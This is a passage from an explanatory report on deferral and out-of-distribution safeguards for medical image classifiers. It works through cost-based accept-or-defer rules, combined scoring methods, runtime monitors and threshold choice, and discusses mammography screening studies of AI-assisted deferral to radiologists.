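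A manufacturer could use an input filter to meet some of these demands, particularly if its device accepts only one kind of image. But the manufacturer has to compare the model's answers with correct diagnoses to get the accuracy figures that Article 15 requires. A count of rejected images would not provide them.

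## How can one rule weigh both dangers in the clinic?

A safeguard that checks only for likely errors may accept an image of a disease absent from the model's training data, while one that checks only for unfamiliar images accepts every mistake the model makes on familiar ones. To guard against both, a hospital can assign a number to the harm of each outcome and then, for each image, choose the action with the lower expected harm.

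### Deriving the rule

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, worked out the best possible rule of this kind. It needs these quantities:

- r(x) is the chance that the model is wrong about image x, if x is familiar.
- g(x) is the density ratio, which is how much more common images like x are among unfamiliar images than among familiar ones.
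- π is the share of unfamiliar images among all those that arrive.
- c_out is the cost of accepting an unfamiliar image.
- c_rej is the cost of deferring an image. (The original rule allows different costs for familiar and unfamiliar images.)
- An ordinary error, meaning an accepted wrong prediction on a familiar image, costs 1.

When an image arrives, nobody knows for certain whether it is familiar. If q is the probability that it is unfamiliar, Bayes' theorem gives the odds:

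- q / (1 − q) = (π / (1 − π)) · g(x)

Accepting the image costs (1 − q) · r(x) + q · c_out on average, and deferring it costs c_rej. The system should accept when the first is no larger than the second. Subtracting q · c_rej from both sides and dividing by 1 − q turns this into:

- Accept when r(x) + (π / (1 − π)) · g(x) · (c_out − c_rej) ≤ c_rej

The first term is the risk of an ordinary error, and the second is the extra risk that the model should not be used on the image at all.

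Suppose 2% of a skin clinic's images are unfamiliar, accepting one of them is as bad as making an ordinary error (c_out = 1), and ten deferrals are as bad as one error (c_rej = 0.1). The clinic receives two photographs: a slightly ambiguous one of an ordinary mole, and a strange one that the model classifies with high confidence.

| | Ordinary mole | Strange photograph |
|---|---|---|
| r(x) | 0.08 | 0.02 |
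| g(x) | 0.5 | 10 |
| Second term | 0.009 | 0.184 |
| Total | 0.089 | 0.204 |
| Decision at c_rej = 0.1 | Accept | Defer |

A safeguard that used only r(x) would accept both, and would trust the strange photograph more.

### Chow's rule and other special cases

If no unfamiliar images ever arrive, π is zero, the second term disappears and the rule becomes:

- Accept when r(x) ≤ c_rej

This is Chow's rule, from 1970. If every error is equally bad, r(x) is 1 minus the probability of the most likely class, so with c_rej = 0.1 the system accepts predictions that have at least a 90% chance of being right. At the other extreme, a hospital that only wanted to keep out unfamiliar images would ignore r(x) and put a threshold on g(x).

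The second term also disappears when c_out equals c_rej, which matters for new scanners. The rule applies the penalty c_out to every accepted unfamiliar image, even if the model reads it correctly. That is reasonable for a knee X-ray sent to a chest model, but for images from a new scanner, the model's error rate on that scanner is a fairer penalty. If the rate is 10%, then c_out is 0.1, the same as the penalty for deferral, and the clinic has no reason to treat the scanner's images differently from any others. If the rate is 60%, the second term is large again.

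The rule can also assign different losses to missed disease and false alarms. r(x) is then the expected loss from the model's answer instead of the probability that the answer is wrong. Suppose a missed cancer has a loss of 1, a false alarm 0.05 and a deferral 0.01, and all images are familiar. The system answers only when the expected loss is no greater than the loss from deferring, so it answers "benign" if the probability of cancer is at most 1%, answers "malignant" if it is at least 80%, and defers everything in between. If both kinds of error had the same loss, the range of deferred cases would be symmetrical around 50%.

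### Why a good shift detector can be a bad safeguard

Researchers call this combined problem selective classification with out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, point out that the safeguard should reject both wrong predictions and unfamiliar images, so it doesn't need to tell them apart. An OOD detector, by contrast, is scored as correct when it accepts a familiar image that the model gets wrong.

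Xia and Bouganis found an example of this conflict. They trained a network on 200 classes of everyday photographs and used iNaturalist plant pictures as the unfamiliar images. The energy score, which is calculated from the logits, was better than the highest class probability at OOD detection but no better at separating unfamiliar images from correct predictions. It did better at OOD detection only because it gave the network's errors scores closer to those of its correct predictions.

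Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) show in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* that relying on class probabilities alone can also lead to arbitrarily bad decisions when new classes appear, because a classifier divides all the probability among the classes it knows. Suppose the true probabilities for a lesion are 9% benign, 1% malignant and 90% some new disease. A perfectly trained two-class model would report 90% benign. If the probabilities for another lesion were 60% benign and 40% malignant, the model would report 60% benign. Chow's rule would defer the second lesion before the first, even though the first is probably a new disease.

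### Three ways to combine the scores

Estimating r(x) is fairly easy, since 1 minus the highest class probability is a reasonable start. Estimating g(x) is harder because it depends on images the developer may never have seen.

Xia and Bouganis avoid estimating it. Their method, called SIRC, starts from a confidence score S_1, such as the highest class probability, and adjusts it with a second score S_2 that tends to be lower for unfamiliar images:

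- SIRC = −(S_1max − S_1) · (1 + exp(−b · (S_2 − a)))

S_1max is the maximum value of S_1, which is 1 for a probability. The settings a and b come from familiar images alone. By default, a is three standard deviations below the average of S_2, and b is 1 divided by the standard deviation. For an image with an average S_2, the second bracket is about 1.05, so the confidence score hardly changes. If S_2 is five standard deviations below average, the bracket is about 8.4. A prediction with 95% confidence then gets a SIRC score of −0.42, the same as a prediction with 60% confidence on an image with an average S_2.

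SIRC multiplies its two parts, so it can do little about an unfamiliar image when the model is almost certain. At 99.99% confidence, the same odd image scores −0.0008, which is better than an ordinary image at 99.9%. The cost-based rule adds its two terms, so a large enough g(x) leads to deferral no matter how confident the model is.

Narasimhan and colleagues derived a rule of the same additive form and proposed two ways to estimate it. One uses existing scores for r(x) and g(x). The other trains a model on familiar images and a "wild" set of unlabelled images, which mixes familiar and unfamiliar ones as a hospital's incoming images would.

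Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, also learn from an unlabelled mixture. Their method, POSCOD, works as follows:

1. Train the classifier as usual, and use 1 minus its highest class probability as r(x).
2. Collect unlabelled images from the place where the model is in use.
3. Train a second, simple classifier to tell the training images from the collected ones, using the first classifier's features.
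4. Correct its output for the familiar images in the collection, which gives an estimate of g(x).
5. Add the two terms, with a weight that depends on the cost of accepting unfamiliar images.
6. Set the threshold so that the system accepts a chosen share of familiar images, such as 90%.

Because the last step fixes the share of familiar images, the user doesn't have to know π, and the number of deferrals depends on how many unfamiliar images turn up.

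### What combining them gained

Combining the scores helps when every distribution is known exactly, as in an artificial problem with one feature and three classes from the 2023 paper by Franc and colleagues. The safeguard had to accept at least 70% of familiar cases and at most 20% of unfamiliar ones. The ideal error detector could not meet these limits. The ideal shift detector could, but 15.7% of the familiar cases it accepted were errors. The best combination of the two lowered that rate to 13.3%.

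The gains on real photographs depend on how accurately g(x) is estimated. The table shows results from *SCOD* for a classifier trained on ImageNet and tested with three collections of unfamiliar images. Each figure is the equally weighted average of the error rate on accepted familiar images and the share of unfamiliar images accepted, averaged over all acceptance rates for familiar images. Lower is better. ASH is an existing OOD score that needs no unfamiliar images.

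| Score | SSB-hard | iNaturalist | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 17.5% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| ASH | 19.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Class probability + ASH | 18.7% | 6.8% | 7.0% |
| Learned density ratio | 14.3% | 12.7% | 13.2% |
| Class probability + learned density ratio | 6.4% | 4.2% | 4.4% |

The last row is far better than either of its parts, which strongly supports the additive rule. But Franc and colleagues estimated the density ratio using examples from the same unfamiliar collection they later tested on, though the test images themselves were new. Unfamiliar images made up half of the unlabelled mixture in the main experiment, although the team reports that the results hold for a wide range of shares. Combining class probability with ASH, which had no examples of unfamiliar images, barely improved on ASH alone, and on SSB-hard the combination was worse than class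 probability alone.

Narasimhan and colleagues tested the rule on ImageNet without using any unfamiliar images for training. They measured the area under a risk-coverage curve on which accepting an unfamiliar image counts three times as much as accepting an error. One version of the rule used the residual, the part of an image's features that lies outside the main directions of variation in the training data. This version had the lowest, and therefore best, area on five of eight collections of unfamiliar images, but was worse than class probability on the other three. On images of colorectal tissue, one of the five, its area was 0.149, compared with 0.161 for SIRC with the same residual and 0.218 for class probability. A second version, which used the overall size of the features instead of the residual, was worse than class probability on all eight.

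SIRC with the residual was a more modest and safer method. It beat class probability on seven of the eight collections and trailed it by only 0.002 on the eighth. A developer who has no examples of the unfamiliar images that will appear in use may prefer such a method, even though it isn't optimal in theory.

All of these tests used everyday photographs as the familiar images. In most, the unfamiliar images came from classes the model had no label for, so accepting one was always a mistake. The results don't show how much the combined rule would help at a hospital where most unfamiliar images come from a new scanner and the model reads many of them correctly.

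### The share and the kind of unfamiliar images are unknown

The decision about the strange skin photograph depends heavily on π, the share of unfamiliar images. If π is 2%, the clinic should defer the photograph. If π is 0.5%, the second term falls from 0.184 to 0.045, the total is 0.065, and the clinic should accept the photograph. The decision changes at about 0.9%. Few clinics know the share that precisely, and it could change overnight if someone connects another machine. Xia and Bouganis note that users can choose the costs but can't control the share and probably know little about it. They also found that the share affects which scores do best.

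The density ratio is a deeper problem. Franc and colleagues proved that no method can learn a nearly optimal safeguard for every possible kind of unfamiliar image from familiar images alone, however many it has. Two hospitals might have identical training images, but one later receives X-rays of children and the other X-rays with metal implants. The best safeguard differs between them, and nothing in the training images shows which one each hospital needs. A score could still work well on children's X-rays, but familiar images alone can't guarantee that it will work well on every other kind of unfamiliar image.

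Collecting unlabelled images helps only if later images resemble them. When Narasimhan and colleagues trained with one set of unfamiliar images and tested on others, the version trained on the unlabelled mixture often did worse than the versions trained without any unfamiliar images. Unfamiliar images may also be scarce in the collection. If 1% of a hospital's images are unfamiliar, a collection of 10,000 contains about 100 of them, possibly of many different kinds.

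### Separate checks in sequence

A hospital can avoid estimating π by running separate checks one after another. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, describe such a system for aviation. Their model finds the runway in images taken from a landing aircraft, and three monitors protect it:

- The operating-domain monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the limits for which engineers designed the system. It uses other sensors, not the image.
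- The OOD monitor measures the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges, and rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
- The out-of-model-scope monitor looks for signs of an error in the model's own internal signals.

The first two can reject an image before the model runs. Under this scheme, most published out-of-distribution detectors count as out-of-model-scope monitors, because they use the model's features or outputs.

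A medical version could check the file's technical information first, then the kind of image, and finally the model's confidence. One advantage is that staff can tell from each alarm what went wrong. A side view sent to a model for frontal views can go back to the technician, while an uncertain diagnosis needs a radiologist.

Dario and colleagues tested their monitors on 2,212 computer-generated images of 79 runways. The model was wrong on 20.2% of the images. Except in the last column, the figures in the table are shares of all images.

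| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Out of model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because together they catch nearly as many errors as the sum of what each catches alone. But most of the apparent gain came from rejecting more images, since the first two monitors were hardly better than chance at picking out errors here. The system rejected 41% of all images, yet the error rate among accepted images fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Accepted images with errors made up 10.5% of all images, compared with about 12% if the same number had been rejected at random.

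The order changed on corrupted images. With medium Gaussian noise, the model was wrong 60% of the time. The OOD monitor rejected every image, while the out-of-model-scope monitor caught only about one error in sixteen. This supports running an input check first, since heavy noise also disturbs the internal signals that the last monitor depends on. But the OOD monitor didn't always reject more images when the corruption caused more errors. It rejected 79% of images with medium fog, which raised the model's error rate to 26%, but only 19% of images with a medium frosted blur, which raised the error rate to 39%. The model had read most of the rejected fog images correctly.

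Separate thresholds also miss cases that are slightly worrying in both ways. Suppose the skin clinic accepts any image with r(x) of at most 0.1 and g(x) of at most 5. An image with values of 0.09 and 4 passes both checks, but the combined rule gives it a total of 0.16 and defers it. If an image could never have come from the familiar distribution, g(x) is infinite and the combined rule always rejects it, as a simple filter would. A sensible design could therefore use fixed checks for clear cases and a combined score for the rest.

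### Choosing a threshold

If r(x), g(x) and π were all known, the threshold would be c_rej. Hospitals often find it easier to set a goal than to choose c_rej, such as an error rate of at most 2% among accepted cases or a limit on how many cases radiologists can read. Franc and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for familiar images, fixing the penalty for deferral, the error rate or the coverage leads to a threshold on r(x) in each case, with only the threshold's value differing.

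A hospital can usually meet a target average error rate with a risk threshold for individual images that is higher than the target. Suppose 900 images each have a 1% chance of error and 100 each have an 8% chance. Accepting all of them gives an expected 17 errors, or 1.7%. A hospital with a 2% target can accept the images with an 8% risk because the safer ones bring down the average. But those 100 patients might not accept that risk, so the hospital may also want a separate limit on the risk for any single image.

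A developer chooses the threshold using labelled images, and choosing it for the wrong goal can make it useless. Dang and colleagues first chose thresholds that gave the best F1 score, but in 116 of 864 experiments the chosen threshold rejected every image. The common practice of accepting 95% of correct predictions avoids this, but it balanced catching errors and keeping correct predictions less well than a threshold chosen for that balance.

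A threshold chosen on familiar images can fail in two ways after a hospital changes scanners. In this invented example, the hospital accepts predictions with a confidence of at least 0.8, and each column covers 1,000 images.

| | Old scanner | New scanner, same confidence | New scanner, lower confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 900 | 900 | 600 |
| Errors among accepted | 18 | 90 | 12 |
| Selective risk | 2% | 10% | 2% |
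| Deferred to clinicians | 100 | 100 | 400 |

In the middle column, the model makes more mistakes but its confidence is unchanged, so the number of deferrals doesn't reveal the problem. In the last column, patients are as safe as before, but the radiologists have four times as much work. The hospital can bring deferrals back to 100 without any labels by lowering the threshold until the system accepts 900 images, but it can't know how many of the 300 newly accepted predictions are wrong until someone checks them. It therefore needs labelled images from the new scanner to control the error rate.

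### Simulated deferral in breast screening

In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (2022), Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues studied deferral on mammograms from the German screening programme. Some of the team worked at Vara, the company that later received clearance for autonomous reading. In their "decision referral" design, the model decides only the examinations it is confident about and refers the rest to a radiologist.

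On data from two screening sites not used in training, the model alone found 84.6% of cancers and correctly cleared 91.3% of healthy women, which was less accurate than the average radiologist. Compared with the radiologist alone, decision referral raised the share of cancers found by the model and radiologist together by 2.6 percentage points and the share of healthy women correctly cleared by 1.0 point. The model correctly identified 63% of examinations as normal. If 60 women in 10,000 have cancer, these gains mean about one or two more cancers found and about 100 fewer false alarms.

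Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*, present CoDoC, a system that learns when to defer to clinicians. On British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual double reading with arbitration, with the same rate of missed cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of the five commercial models tested, without missing more disease.

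Both studies were simulations based on readings that radiologists had made during their normal work, in which most examinations are easy. Radiologists might read differently if a computer sent them only the difficult ones.

### Is the clinician better on the deferred cases?

The cost-based rule treats c_rej as a fixed number, but deferral helps a patient only if the clinician is more likely to be right. If w is the cost of the clinician's time and e(x) is the clinician's chance of error on image x, the cost of deferral is w + e(x). For familiar images, the rule becomes:

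- Defer when r(x) − e(x) > w

Suppose an error counts as a loss of 1, a radiologist's reading adds 0.02, and the model has a 40% chance of being wrong about a lung nodule. If the radiologist has a 10% chance of being wrong, deferring to them lowers the expected loss from 0.40 to 0.12. If the nodule looks so misleading that the radiologist has a 45% chance of being wrong, deferring raises the expected loss to 0.47, and a biopsy or another scan might be better. A score that perfectly ranks cases by the model's chance of error would rank these two nodules equally.

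CoDoC is designed around this comparison. It learns from the hospital's records of the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the confirmed diagnosis in past cases, and estimates at which scores the clinician is more likely than the model to be right. It doesn't need the images or access to the model's internals. It assumes that the relation between scores and errors stays the same, but a new scanner can change that relation.

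The German results suggest that radiologists were better than the model on the referred mammograms. The model was less accurate than the radiologists overall but more accurate on the examinations it decided itself, so its disadvantage must have come from the ones it referred.

### Deferral with real patients

Prospective studies have so far kept a radiologist involved in every case. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 463,094 women at 12 German sites, where radiologists could choose whether to use Vara's system. The system marked clearly normal examinations and warned radiologists when they had called an examination normal that it had scored as highly suspicious. These warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the system and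 5.7 without it. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 for further tests with the system and 38.3 without it. Some of the difference could reflect which examinations radiologists chose to use the system for, although the team adjusted for known differences.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported screening, in which a risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI)* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI-supported screening required 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The false-positive rates were similar, at 1.5% of women with AI support and 1.4% with standard reading.

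The rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next, is a better measure of missed dangerous cancers than the detection rate, because some of the extra cancers a system finds might never have caused harm. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI in the MASAI study*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse.

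These trials used the model's estimate of cancer risk to direct radiologists' attention, so they don't show what a separate term for unfamiliar images would add. They also can't show how many cancers the system would miss if it closed the low-risk examinations by itself, because a radiologist still read each one.
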